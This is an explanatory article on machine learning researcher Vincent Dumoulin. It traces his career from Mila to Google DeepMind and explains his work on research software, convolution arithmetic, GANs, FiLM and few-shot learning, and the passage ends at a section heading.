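# Vincent Dumoulin: career and research from Mila to Google DeepMind

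## Training in Montréal, research software and the move to Google

Vincent Dumoulin is a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. Dumoulin works on machine learning, in which programs get better at a task by adjusting themselves to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Dumoulin trained at the Université de Montréal, in Yoshua Bengio's deep learning group, now called Mila. Dumoulin's first papers, from 2013, describe software for other researchers. Later papers cover models that generate images, then networks that learn a task from a handful of examples, and most recently making trained models forget data and learning from human judgements. Nearly all of the papers are joint work.

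### The career on paper

Dumoulin's profile pages at Mila and Google don't list dates of study or employment, so a timeline has to rely mostly on the addresses in his papers and on his old blog.

- August 2013: Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013), in *Pylearn2*, placed Dumoulin in the computer science department of the Université de Montréal. The software came from LISA, as Bengio's laboratory was then known.
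- January 2014: Dumoulin mentioned, in the blog post *Speech Synthesis* (2014), taking Bengio's class on representation learning that semester.
- June 2015: van Merriënboer, Bahdanau and colleagues (2015), in *Blocks and Fuel*, gave Dumoulin's address under the laboratory's newer name, the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA).
- October 17, 2016: Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, listed Dumoulin at the Université de Montréal and the other two at Google Brain, then Google's deep learning research team.
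- January 12, 2018: Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, still printed MILA beside Dumoulin's name in the version of this date.
- July 9, 2018: The article *Feature-wise transformations* (2018) came out. It is the earliest paper on Google Research's *Vincent Dumoulin*, the company's profile page.
- April 2023: Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind.

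Dumoulin had therefore probably joined Google by the middle of 2018, but the evidence is thin. Google may have added the July article to the profile later, and Dumoulin and Visin may have left an old address in their guide when they revised it. He had coauthors at Google Brain in 2016, which is consistent with an internship there, but neither profile mentions one.

Neither Mila's page *Vincent Dumoulin* nor dblp's page of the same name gives a title, year or supervisor for the doctoral thesis. Mila's page says only "Alumni", with no degree or dates, and dblp, a public index of computer science publications, listed no thesis as of April 2025. Aaron Courville, a researcher at MILA, is a plausible supervisor because his name comes last on five papers that Dumoulin coauthored in 2016 and 2017, and in machine learning the last place usually goes to the senior author. But that is a guess based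 on convention, and Bengio holds the same place on Dumoulin's papers from 2013 to 2015.

In the index, Courville is a coauthor throughout the Montréal years, from a 2013 paper on the difficulty of building early neural networks in physical hardware to the 2016 paper on adversarially learned inference, a generative method. Hugo Larochelle first appears in 2019 and shares nine works with Dumoulin by 2025. Eleni Triantafillou also first appears in 2019, with Meta-Dataset, a test of learning from few examples, and later led the report on a competition in machine unlearning. Dumoulin also continued to publish with colleagues from Montréal. Pascal Lamblin, Pierre-Antoine Manzagol and Kelvin Xu worked on both Meta-Dataset and Theano, the laboratory's main piece of software, and Bart van Merriënboer, first author of the Blocks and Fuel paper, is a coauthor again from 2023. The most recent paper listed,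 on modelling individual people's preferences, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, according to ML Anthology's *Dumoulin, Vincent*.

dblp also files under the same name a group of papers from 2022 to 2024 on arbiter PUFs, circuits that identify a chip by the small irregularities of its manufacture. Wenjing Rao and Natasha Devroye are coauthors on all of them. No coauthor of these papers appears on any of the machine learning papers, and neither Mila nor Google lists a single one. They look like the work of a namesake.

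### How a network learns, and what Theano automated

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. To train the network, a researcher chooses a loss, which measures how far the output is from the right answer, and changes the parameters to reduce the loss. The gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, gives the direction of the change.

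The smallest possible network computes output = w × x, with a single parameter w that starts at 1. For the input 2 and the right answer 6, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so increasing w reduces the error. Subtracting 0.1 times the slope from w gives w = 2.6, which raises the output to 5.2 and reduces the error to 0.64. Real training repeats this step over many examples, with thousands or millions of parameters.

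Working out the slopes by hand is tedious for a long formula, and every change to the formula means starting again. Theano, a Python library in development since 2008, automates this. The user writes the loss as a mathematical expression, which Theano stores as a graph of variables and operations. As Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) explain in *Theano*, the software then works backwards through the graph from the loss to the parameters, applying the chain rule of calculus at each operation. It never needs the full table of slopes between one layer and the next, which would have a million entries for a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs. Each operation combines the slopes it receives with its own and, in this example, passes on only a thousand numbers.

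The result is part of the graph, so a user can build new expressions from a gradient or differentiate it again. Before running anything, Theano simplifies the graph, removes what the output does not need and generates fast code for an ordinary processor or a graphics card. The user switches between the two with one setting. Dumoulin is one of more than a hundred people credited on the 2016 paper, which lists them alphabetically, so the order does not show how much each person contributed.

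### Pylearn2, Blocks and Fuel

Theano still left researchers to load the data, loop over it, decide when to stop and save the results. Pylearn2, a library on top of Theano, split this work into separate components. A Dataset supplied the examples, a Model held the parameters and produced Theano expressions, and a TrainingAlgorithm fitted the model to the data, usually by minimising a Cost, the library's word for a loss. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, most other libraries of the time put most of this work in the model. In scikit-learn, for example, a model generally comes with its own complete training method, which no other model can use. A Pylearn2 user with a new idea about the loss could replace the Cost and keep everything else. A short settings file could describe a whole experiment, so people who did not use the library could still read the file and reproduce the experiment.

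The separation was useful in unusual cases such as Boltzmann machines, an early family of generative models whose loss takes too much computation to calculate exactly. For one method of training them, the Pylearn2 Cost returned no loss value, only an estimate of the gradient from random samples. The standard training algorithm ran on it without modification.

Committees at LISA had drafted the design of Pylearn2 in late 2010, and Dumoulin was the fourth of nine authors on the paper three years later. Dumoulin's own part is easier to see in two blog posts of October 2014. Dumoulin (2014), in *Your models in Pylearn2*, addressed people who had a working Theano model and thought that moving it to Pylearn2 would cost too much effort. The post reduces the job to two pieces of code:

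- A Cost class asks the model for its output, compares the output with the right answers and returns the loss as a Theano expression. Code that already exists in the library derives the gradient.
- A Model class lists its parameters, declares the format of its inputs and outputs, and contains one method that turns the former into the latter. The method can have any name, provided the Cost calls it by that name.

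That method can contain anything Theano can express. Dumoulin described prototyping this way, writing a new model as one large block of fixed expressions and tidying it into reusable parts only as the research went on. The post's main advice is that "It's alright to stick to the bare minimum."

The other post, *Introducing the VAE framework in Pylearn2* (2014), announced a case where the tidying had gone all the way. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generative model, that is, a model that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. One network, the encoder, turns an example x into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers z. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds x from a z drawn at random from that distribution. The loss has two terms:

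loss = expected reconstruction error of x + KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is the prior, a fixed or simple distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z | x) is from p(z). If the two are kept close, one can draw a z from the prior after training and run the decoder to get a new example. But a random draw has no slope, so the gradient cannot pass from the decoder back to the encoder. The standard remedy is to write z = μ + σ × ε, where the encoder computes μ and σ and only the noise ε is random. z then has ordinary slopes with respect to μ and σ, so the gradient can reach the encoder.

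Dumoulin wrote separate classes for the prior, the two conditional distributions and the KL term. If an exact formula for the KL term exists, as it does when both distributions are Gaussian with independent components, the software finds it. Otherwise, it uses random sampling. The worked example compresses images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 100 numbers. Dumoulin had first ported Theano code by Joost van Amersfoort to reproduce the experiments of Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, and later made it modular.

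Pylearn2 was poorly suited to some problems, including the speech synthesis project in Bengio's class. For the project, Dumoulin tried to add TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences, to the library. Pylearn2 was mostly built for data in a matrix with one example per row, but recordings differ in length. In *State of TIMIT dataset in Pylearn2* (2014), Dumoulin considered two solutions. Cutting every recording into overlapping windows of equal length would fit the matrix format but store the same sound many times. Keeping the recordings whole, with a separate list of starting points to visit, would use less memory but require a new kind of iterator. Dumoulin chose the second and told readers in a hurry to work in Theano directly.

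Blocks and Fuel, which MILA released in 2015, had a looser structure. Blocks labels the variables in Theano's own graph by role, such as weight or bias, and by the component they belong to, rather than wrapping Theano in new objects called models and layers. A researcher can then select variables by label and change them in bulk. Van Merriënboer and colleagues give the example of adding random noise only to the weights of one type of unit inside one named component. Blocks included several components for sequences, such as LSTM units, which carry information from one step of a sequence to the next.

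Fuel, which handled data, started as part of Blocks before its developers saw that other frameworks could use it too. It converts published datasets to one file format, crops or shuffles examples on the fly, and does this in a separate process so that training does not wait. Each converted file records the command and software versions used to create it. Reproducibility was an explicit aim of both tools. Their developers even rewrote a module of Python's standard library so that an experiment could stop in the middle of a pass over the data and resume later with the same final result.

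Pylearn2, Blocks and Fuel each became inactive within about five years. David Warde-Farley, one of Pylearn2's main authors, told a user on Google Groups' *pylearn-dev* in April 2016 that nobody maintained the library any more. Its front page, in the copy at Ecosyste.ms' *Pylearn2*, pointed readers to Blocks, Keras and Lasagne. Fuel's latest release was in October 2016, according to Snyk's *fuel*, and the Blocks code last changed in February 2019. The laboratory developed Theano for longer, about nine years, until 2017, when Bocco (2017) reported in *Announcing Theano 1.0.0* that MILA would stop developing it. Later frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch also derive gradients automatically, which was Theano's central idea.

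### Convolution arithmetic and checkerboards

Dumoulin wrote a guide to convolutions in 2016 with Francesco Visin of the Politecnico di Milano. It has aged better than the software, partly because its formulas hold in every common framework. The guide contains no new discovery. Dumoulin and Visin wanted to explain a subject that beginners found intimidating and that earlier papers had covered with, in their words, "various degrees of clarity".

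A convolutional network, the usual kind for images at the time, does not connect every output to every pixel. It slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each stop it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into an output grid. The same weights serve every location, which saves parameters and preserves the layout of the picture. The trouble for a newcomer is that the size of the output depends on several choices at once, and a wrong guess produces layers that do not fit together. Along one side of a square image, the rule is

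o = floor( (i + 2p − k) / s ) + 1

where o is the output size, i the input size, k the kernel size, p the number of zeros added at each edge (padding), and s the stride, the distance the kernel moves at each step. "Floor" means rounding down.

Dumoulin and Visin derive the output size by counting the kernel's positions. Padding widens the image to i + 2p, so when the kernel is against the left edge, i + 2p − k cells remain to its right. Dividing by the stride and rounding down gives the number of steps, and adding 1 counts the starting position. With a 5 × 5 image, a 3 × 3 kernel, one border of zeros and a stride of 2, the kernel takes (5 + 2 − 3) / 2 = 2 steps, so the output is 3 × 3. A 6 × 6 image also gives a 3 × 3 output, because 5 / 2 rounds down to 2, and the kernel never touches the last row and column of the padded image.

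The rounding matters when a network has to turn a small grid into a large one, as it must when it generates an image. The operation for this is the transposed convolution, which the guide explains with a matrix. If a 4 × 4 image is flattened into 16 numbers, applying a 3 × 3 kernel with stride 1 and no padding is the same as multiplying by a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns. Each row contains the nine kernel weights at shifted positions. The result is 4 numbers, which form a 2 × 2 output. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns gives a new matrix that turns 4 numbers into 16. Training already uses this swapped matrix to send gradients back through the layer, so a transposed convolution is a convolution with its forward and backward passes exchanged.

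What comes back is the shape of the original image and not its content. For that reason Dumoulin and Visin advise against the common name "deconvolution", which in mathematics means a true inverse. Even the shape is ambiguous once the stride exceeds 1. Since images of size 5 and 6 both shrink to 3, a layer that starts from 3 needs an extra number to settle which size to return to. The guide calls it a, and the size of the enlarged output o′ for an input of size i′ is

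o′ = s(i′ − 1) + a + k − 2p

For a transposed convolution with i′ = 3, k = 3, p = 1 and s = 2, the output size is 5 when a = 0 and 6 when a = 1.

Dumoulin, Augustus Odena and Chris Olah examined a visible side effect of the same operation in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, published in the online journal *Distill*. Images from neural networks often showed a faint checkerboard pattern, strongest in areas of vivid colour. They traced the pattern to uneven overlap. In a transposed convolution (the "deconvolution" of the title), each input value contributes to a window of k output cells, and neighbouring windows start s cells apart. If s does not divide k, some cells receive contributions from more input values than others.

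The uneven overlap is visible in a single row. With kernel size k = 3 and stride s = 2, three input values contribute to output cells 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, so the seven cells receive 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1 contributions. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so cells with four contributions sit among cells with two and one. With k = 4 and s = 2, the counts in a row are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which is uniform except at the edges. A network could in principle learn weights that cancel the unevenness, but in practice networks struggle to do so completely.

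Odena and colleagues proposed an alternative called resize-convolution, which first enlarges the grid by ordinary image resizing and then applies a normal convolution, whose windows overlap evenly. The checkerboard pattern disappeared in the range of settings they tried. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* opens with published images that show the flaw, including some from a 2016 paper by Dumoulin and colleagues.

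## Generative models and ways of steering a network

Dumoulin's research on generative models began with Boltzmann machines. By 2016 it had moved on to generative adversarial networks and an efficient way to make one network perform many tasks.

### Boltzmann machines on physical hardware

A restricted Boltzmann machine has two layers of on-off units, one for the data and one hidden, with weighted connections between the layers. The weights give every possible pattern a probability. Training requires random samples from the model, which a digital computer produces by repeatedly updating the two layers in turn. Sampling gets harder as training goes on, because the likely patterns form groups separated by very unlikely ones, and the procedure rarely moves between groups. In December 2013, Dumoulin, Goodfellow and colleagues considered avoiding this problem in *On the Challenges of Physical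 Implementations of RBMs* by reading samples off a physical device that naturally settles into states with the right probabilities. Their test case was the D-Wave Two, a quantum computer with 512 units.

The device stores its weights imprecisely, limits their size and connects only units that lie close together. Dumoulin, the first author, and three coauthors simulated each limitation separately to see which did the most harm. Limiting the size of the weights made little difference as long as they could reach 1. Noise in the weights did more harm, though training with the same noise undid part of it. The missing connections did the most. A model of handwritten digits still worked with half its connections removed at random, but the D-Wave layout removes over 99% of them, and samples from a model with that layout barely looked like digits. The simulation left out the hardware's main attraction,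 which is faster and more varied samples, so the results rank the limitations but don't show whether such a machine would be worth using.

### How a GAN works, and what it lacks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) avoids the sampling problem because it produces an example in a single pass. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method at the Université de Montréal in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Dumoulin was not one of the paper's eight authors.

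A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs the probability D(x) that it came from the training data. The two compete over a single quantity:

min over G, max over D: E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

E stands for an average, taken over real images in the first term and random codes in the second. Training alternates between changing the discriminator to raise the sum and the generator to lower it. The generator never receives a real image and learns only from gradients that pass back through the discriminator.

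In the ideal case, the generator's images end up distributed exactly like the training data, and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes the usual training procedures as practical methods rather than exact solvers. In practice, the generator may map many codes to the same image, a failure known as mode collapse, or the discriminator may get too far ahead. If the discriminator gives a generated image a 0.01 probability of being real, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to its raw score, before conversion to a probability, has a magnitude of only 0.01, so the generator barely learns. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested instead training the generator to increase log D(G(z)), which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point.

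This procedure provides no way to get from an image back to its code. Such an inverse would be useful because codes can describe what is in an image. In a GAN trained on faces, for example, certain directions in the space of codes correspond to gender or the presence of eyeglasses. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training an extra network to predict the code z from the image x. Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016) argue in *Adversarial Feature Learning* that because such a network learns from generated images, it may do badly on real ones unless the generator reproduces the data perfectly.

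### Adversarially learned inference

Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarially Learned Inference*, trained the inverse together with the generator. Dumoulin was the first of seven authors, and the experiments ran on the laboratory's own Theano, Blocks and Fuel. The method adds an encoder, as in a variational autoencoder, and changes what the discriminator receives. One round of training goes as follows:

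1. The encoder takes a real image x and computes a code ẑ, which gives the pair (x, ẑ).
2. The generator takes a random code z and produces an image x̃, which gives the pair (x̃, z).
3. The discriminator receives both pairs and estimates, for each, the probability that it came from the encoder.
4. The discriminator's parameters change to improve these estimates, while those of the encoder and generator change to make them worse.

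With G_z for the encoder and G_x for the generator, the objective is

min over G, max over D: E[ log D(x, G_z(x)) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G_x(z), z)) ]

This is the GAN objective with pairs in place of single images. The encoder's output can include random noise, and gradients are backpropagated through the sampling step as in a variational autoencoder.

Donahue and colleagues give an intuitive argument, for the case without noise, that the encoder should learn to invert the generator even though neither ever processes the other's output. If the encoder turns x into z but the generator does not turn z back into x, only the encoder could have produced the pair (x, z), so a perfect discriminator identifies its origin with certainty. The two networks can prevent this only by being inverses of each other.

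Donahue and colleagues had independently developed the same model, which they called a bidirectional GAN, or BiGAN. Their paper came out in May 2016 and the Montréal one in June, and each group acknowledged the other's work. The main difference was that the BiGAN encoder was deterministic and the Montréal encoder was random. Dumoulin and colleagues found that the difference mattered little in practice, because their encoder tended to become deterministic during training.

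At the ideal solution, the encoder and generator invert each other perfectly, but real training does not reach it. When Dumoulin and colleagues encoded an image and decoded the result, the reconstruction was sharp but often wrong. Objects moved or changed colour, and in extreme cases became different objects. The errors were worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, than on simpler data. The objective does not compare an image with its reconstruction, but the team attributed the errors to underfitting, meaning that the networks had not learned the data well enough. A variational autoencoder, by contrast, typically puts things in the right place but blurs them. Later researchers worked on the problem, and *Decomposed Adversarial Learned Inference* (2020) offered a variant meant to make the encoder and generator agree more consistently.

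The codes were nevertheless useful for semi-supervised learning, in which only a few of the training examples have labels. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Dumoulin and colleagues took features from the trained encoder and fitted a simple classifier to 1,000 labelled images. It misclassified 19.14% of the test images, against 22.18% for an earlier method that took its features from a GAN's discriminator. In a stronger version, the discriminator also learned to name the digit, and the error fell to 7.42%. The best earlier GAN had 8.11%. They ran the stronger version on CIFAR-10 as well, with these error rates in percent:

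| Labelled examples | Earlier GAN | Adversarially learned inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.83 ± 2.01 | 19.98 ± 0.89 |
| 2,000 | 19.61 ± 2.09 | 19.09 ± 0.44 |
| 4,000 | 18.63 ± 2.32 | 17.99 ± 1.62 |
| 8,000 | 17.72 ± 1.82 | 17.05 ± 1.49 |

The new method performs better than the earlier GAN in every row, but always by less than the uncertainty of the earlier GAN's result. Perhaps a more convincing advantage is that it didn't use an extra training technique that the earlier GAN had needed.

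A further experiment tested whether learning the encoder alongside the generator also improves the generator. The data were points in 25 clusters on a grid. Over ten runs each, the new method reached an average of 13.4 clusters and an ordinary GAN reached 10.4, but the spread between runs was large (5.8 and 9.2, respectively). Adding an encoder to a finished GAN worked less well than training everything together. A variational autoencoder easily reached all 25 clusters but also put points in the empty space between them.

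### The gradient penalty

GANs remained hard to train, and a small change in design could make training fail. Early in 2017, Martin Arjovsky and two colleagues proposed the Wasserstein GAN, which measures the gap between real and generated data as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. This measure changes smoothly as the generator changes, while an ordinary GAN's measure may not.

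A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic, which can output any number instead of a probability and learns to score real images higher than generated ones. The difference in scores equals the work needed for the reshaping only if the critic's output changes by at most 1 when its input moves by a distance of 1. Arjovsky's team enforced this limit by clipping, which forces every weight back into a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, after each update.

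Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) described the problems caused by weight clipping in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. Dumoulin was the fourth of five authors, and Arjovsky was the third. Critics with clipped weights learned very simple functions that missed much of the structure in the data, and their weights clustered at the two ends of the permitted range. In a 12-layer critic, the gradient also grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer, depending on the range. For example, if every layer halves the gradient, about 1/4,000 of it is left after 12 layers.

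Their alternative acts on the critic's slope directly. For a real image x and a generated image x̃, the critic's loss is

D(x̃) − D(x) + λ( ‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1 )²

The first two terms reward the critic for scoring the real image higher. In the last term, x̂ is a random point on the straight line between the two images, ‖∇D(x̂)‖ is the steepness of the critic there, and λ is 10. A steepness of 1.5 adds a penalty of 10 × 0.5² = 2.5, and so does a steepness of 0.5. Checking the steepness everywhere is impossible. Gulrajani and colleagues chose these lines because they could prove that the best critic has a steepness of exactly 1 along lines between matched real and generated points.

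In their main test of stability, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 network designs at random, varying properties such as depth and width, and trained each with both an ordinary GAN and the new penalty. They rated the images with the Inception score, an automatic measure based on an image classifier. With the penalty, 189 designs scored above 5.0, compared with 42 for the ordinary GAN. Above 7.0, the counts were 109 and 6. They cautioned that they had chosen the set of designs to show where their method succeeds. In another test, on pictures of bedrooms, the penalty was the only one of four methods that successfully trained every design they tried with one group of settings, including a network 101 layers deep.

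The method improved reliability more than image quality for any given design. With equivalent networks, its images were about as good as an ordinary GAN's, and training took longer. But being able to try more designs led to a record Inception score of 7.86 for CIFAR-10 without labels. In the same comparison, adversarially learned inference scored 5.34, the lowest of seven methods, although Dumoulin and colleagues had judged its images as good as those of other GANs.

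Other researchers soon questioned the details of the penalty. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) argued for penalising only slopes above 1, which is all the speed limit requires, and reported more stable training that depended less on λ. Gulrajani and colleagues had tried this version and found it slightly worse, though not by a statistically significant margin. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objected that the penalty applies only at the sampled points and leaves large regions unchecked.

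GANs gave the best results in image generation "for a long time", according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). By 2023, diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps, had overtaken them.

### One network for many painting styles

*A Learned Representation For Artistic Style* (Dumoulin, Shlens and Kudlur, October 2016) addresses a different problem, redrawing a photograph in the style of a given painting. Dumoulin was the first author, and the paper lists all three authors at Google Brain. Dumoulin's papers from 2017 give the Montréal address again, so the stay was probably temporary.

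The standard approach compares images through the features of a network already trained to classify photographs. Two images have similar content if their high-level features are close, and similar style if their low-level features have similar statistics. The first version was slow because it adjusted the new picture step by step until it matched the photograph in content and the painting in style. Later versions trained a network to do the conversion in one pass, but each network could apply the style of only one painting, so an app with 32 styles would have needed 32 networks.

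Dumoulin and colleagues trained one network for all the styles. They found, to their surprise, that the styles could share every convolutional weight. Each style needed only its own scale γ and shift β for each feature map, the grid of values that one kernel produces:

new value = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature map for the current image. The fraction removes the map's original level and contrast, and γ and β set new ones. In a typical network of about 1.6 million parameters, around 3,000, or 0.2%, were specific to each style. The network also used resize-convolution to avoid checkerboard patterns.

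Sharing weights across styles reduced quality only slightly. A network trained on ten Monet paintings matched ten separate networks in style, with about 9% higher content loss. Another network handled 32 very different works. To add a new painting, Dumoulin and colleagues froze the shared weights and trained only a new γ and β. After 5,000 steps, the results were comparable to those of a new network trained for 40,000. Averaging the γ and β values of two styles produced a smooth blend of both. The researchers suggested that the shared weights might contain "elements of style" that are strengthened or weakened for each painting, but they did not test the idea.

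The network still needed separate training for each painting it imitated. Ghiasi, Lee and colleagues (2017) removed that step in *Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network* by using a second network to predict the scales and shifts from a painting. They trained it on roughly 80,000 paintings, and it also worked on paintings outside that collection. Dumoulin was the fourth of five authors.

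### FiLM: steering by a question

If a painting can set the scales and shifts, so can something that is not an image at all. In Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, it was a question in English. Dumoulin was again the fourth of five authors. The name stands for feature-wise linear modulation, and the operation is simply

FiLM(F) = γ × F + β

where F is a feature of the image, and another network computes γ and β from the question. If F = 2, γ = 1.5 and β = −1, the result is 2. With γ = 0 the result is −1 whatever the feature was, and the next operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, switches the feature off.

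Perez and colleagues tested this on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects with questions such as whether there are fewer tiny yellow cylinders than yellow metal cubes. One network processed the question word by word and produced a γ and a β for each of 128 feature maps in each of four blocks of the image network. The question could affect the answer only through those 1,024 numbers.

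FiLM answered 97.7% of the questions correctly, while people scored 92.6%. The best earlier model trained only on images, questions and answers had reached 95.5%, so FiLM roughly halved the error rate. Another model scored 96.9%, but it had also been trained on 700,000 step-by-step solutions. FiLM's accuracy was striking in 2017 because many researchers thought such questions required a network with reasoning steps built into its structure, and FiLM had no such steps.

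Perez and colleagues then tested which parts of the model mattered. Replacing every β with its average lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point, while doing the same to γ lowered it by 65.4 points, so the trained model relied mostly on scaling. Many values of γ were close to zero, which suppresses a feature, and 36% were negative. Modulating only the first of the four blocks still gave 97.3% validation accuracy. FiLM also worked well when it did not directly follow normalisation, the step that removes a feature map's original level and contrast. Earlier methods, including the one for painting styles, had always placed the two together.

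The model had also partly memorised its training data. In one version of CLEVR, cubes and cylinders have separate sets of colours during training and swap them for the test, which cut the model's accuracy from 98.3% to 75.6%. Perez and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by doing arithmetic on the model's scales and shifts. For a question about cyan cubes, a combination missing from training, they took the values for cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. The method applied to only a third of the questions, but raised accuracy on those from 71.5% to 80.7%. Further training on the swapped colours helped far more, but worsened results on the original ones.

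On questions that people had written freely about the same kind of scene, the model scored 75.9% after extra training, against 66.6% for the best competing model. Its score was still far below 97.7%, even though the pictures were simple computer drawings.

*Feature-wise transformations*, a *Distill* article of July 2018 with Dumoulin as the first of seven authors, brought the two lines of work together. It shows that many existing methods were special cases of FiLM. For example, WaveNet, a speech generator, used only the shift to choose a speaker's voice, and LSTM units use only a scale, limited to values between 0 and 1. Dumoulin and his co-authors proposed treating the full list of scales and shifts as a representation of the task, such as imitating a painting or answering a question. On this view, a model can fail because it computes the wrong scales and shifts for a task that the main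 network could do, as with the cyan cubes, or because the main network lacks the necessary features. A style network that has never trained on stripes, for instance, may be unable to draw a zebra pattern with any scales and shifts.

When the authors plotted the scales and shifts of the two models, they found no single mechanism. Some feature maps varied mainly in scale and others in shift. There were separate clusters in the question-answering model, for example for matte and shiny objects, but not in the style model. The authors wrote that they were still very surprised that such simple changes could have such large effects. The article's examples also include few-shot learning, where a handful of labelled examples determines the scales and shifts. Some diffusion models use the same operation to adjust the network to the amount of noise remaining in an image.

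## Learning new tasks from few examples

At Google, Dumoulin turned to few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new task from a handful of labelled examples. He did much of this work with Eleni Triantafillou and Hugo Larochelle. He began with images in 2019 and later moved to animal sounds, where labelled examples are often scarce.

### Episodes and Meta-Dataset

Researchers test few-shot learning with small exercises called episodes. Suppose an episode has five bird species that weren't in the model's earlier training, with three labelled photographs of each. These 15 photographs are the support set, from which the model learns to tell the species apart. It then names the species in 50 other photographs, the query set. Its score is the share it gets right, and guessing would score 20%.

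Researchers prepare a model for this in two main ways. In transfer learning, they train a network on one large classification task and then adapt it to the support set. In meta-learning, training itself consists of episodes. In each episode, the model learns from a support set and makes predictions on a query set, and its errors on the query set determine how its parameters change. Over many episodes, it should get better at learning from small support sets.

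By 2019, recent methods all scored about the same on the two standard benchmarks, which made it hard to tell strong methods from weak ones. One benchmark consisted of handwritten characters and the other of 100 classes of photographs. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combined ten image datasets into a harder test, including ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), handwritten characters, aircraft, birds, fungi and quick sketches. Dumoulin, the third of eleven authors, helped add datasets, programmed one of the tested methods and worked on making the data load faster.

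Episodes in the new benchmark vary much more. Most have between 5 and 50 classes, and the support set contains up to 500 images, divided unevenly among the classes. Some require distinguishing similar classes, such as characters of the same alphabet. Two datasets, traffic signs and the everyday scenes of MSCOCO, are used only for testing, which therefore includes new kinds of images as well as new classes.

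The paper also introduced a method of its own, Proto-MAML, which combines two existing meta-learners. The first, prototypical networks, averages the features of each class's support images into a prototype and assigns a query image to the nearest one. The second, MAML, learns starting values for a network's parameters from which a few gradient steps on the support set produce a good classifier. The link between them is a line of algebra. If f is the list of features of a query image and c the prototype of a class, the negative squared distance between them is

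−‖f − c‖² = −‖f‖² + 2c·f − ‖c‖²

The term −‖f‖² is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. The remaining terms form a linear layer with weights 2c and constant −‖c‖². With a single feature f = 3 and prototypes at 2 and 6, the two classes score 8 and 0, so the class with the nearer prototype wins. Proto-MAML initializes its last layer with these weights and constants, then trains the whole network by gradient descent on the support set.

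Triantafillou and colleagues ranked seven methods on each dataset. After training on eight datasets, Proto-MAML had the best average rank, 1.5, ahead of prototypical networks at 2.85 and plain fine-tuning at 3.6. But its accuracy was only 41.7% on MSCOCO, and on traffic signs it reached 52.4%, compared with 66.7% for fine-tuning.

Varied training data helped less than one might expect. Compared with training on ImageNet alone, using all eight datasets raised Proto-MAML's accuracy on handwritten characters from 63.4% to 82.7% and on sketches from 51.5% to 66.8%, but lowered its accuracy on MSCOCO from 43.7% to 41.7%. A control experiment also weakened the case for meta-learning. The team trained networks as ordinary classifiers and used the meta-learners' procedures only at test time. When all networks trained on ImageNet alone, training in episodes usually gave a small advantage over this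 control. With all eight datasets, the advantage often disappeared, and training in episodes sometimes reduced accuracy.

### A universal template

The next method handled varied training data by sharing only part of the network across datasets. In *Learning a Universal Template for Few-shot Dataset Generalization*, Triantafillou, Larochelle and colleagues (2021) trained one set of convolutional weights on all eight datasets together and gave each dataset its own FiLM parameters, the scales and shifts described in the previous section. Dumoulin was the last of four authors. Training on an image of a bird changes the shared weights and the bird parameters, but not the parameters for sketches. The shared weights therefore have to suit every dataset, and the team called them a universal template.

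A new dataset has no FiLM parameters, so the method finds them using the support set. A separate small network, the Blender, estimates how likely the support images are to come from each training dataset. The method then averages the existing parameters, weighted by these probabilities. If the Blender gives sketches 0.7 and handwritten characters 0.3, and one scale parameter is 1.2 for sketches and 0.8 for characters, the new scale starts at 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.08. A few gradient steps on the support set, six in the main experiments, then adjust the FiLM parameters while everything else stays fixed.

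On five datasets not used in training, the template averaged 69.9% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for the next best method. It beat two methods with about eight times as many parameters by more than 5 points. On new classes from datasets used in training, one of those two larger methods scored higher, with 77.3% against the template's 76.2%.

Triantafillou and colleagues also ran experiments that bear on the two kinds of failure described in the 2018 *Distill* article (wrong scales and shifts, and missing features). The average on unseen datasets fell to 64.4% when they started from neutral scales and shifts instead of the Blender's, even with the same gradient steps afterwards. It fell to 57.8% when they trained the shared weights on ImageNet alone, even with the Blender. The features in the shared network apparently mattered more than the initial scales and shifts.

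### Transfer learning against meta-learning

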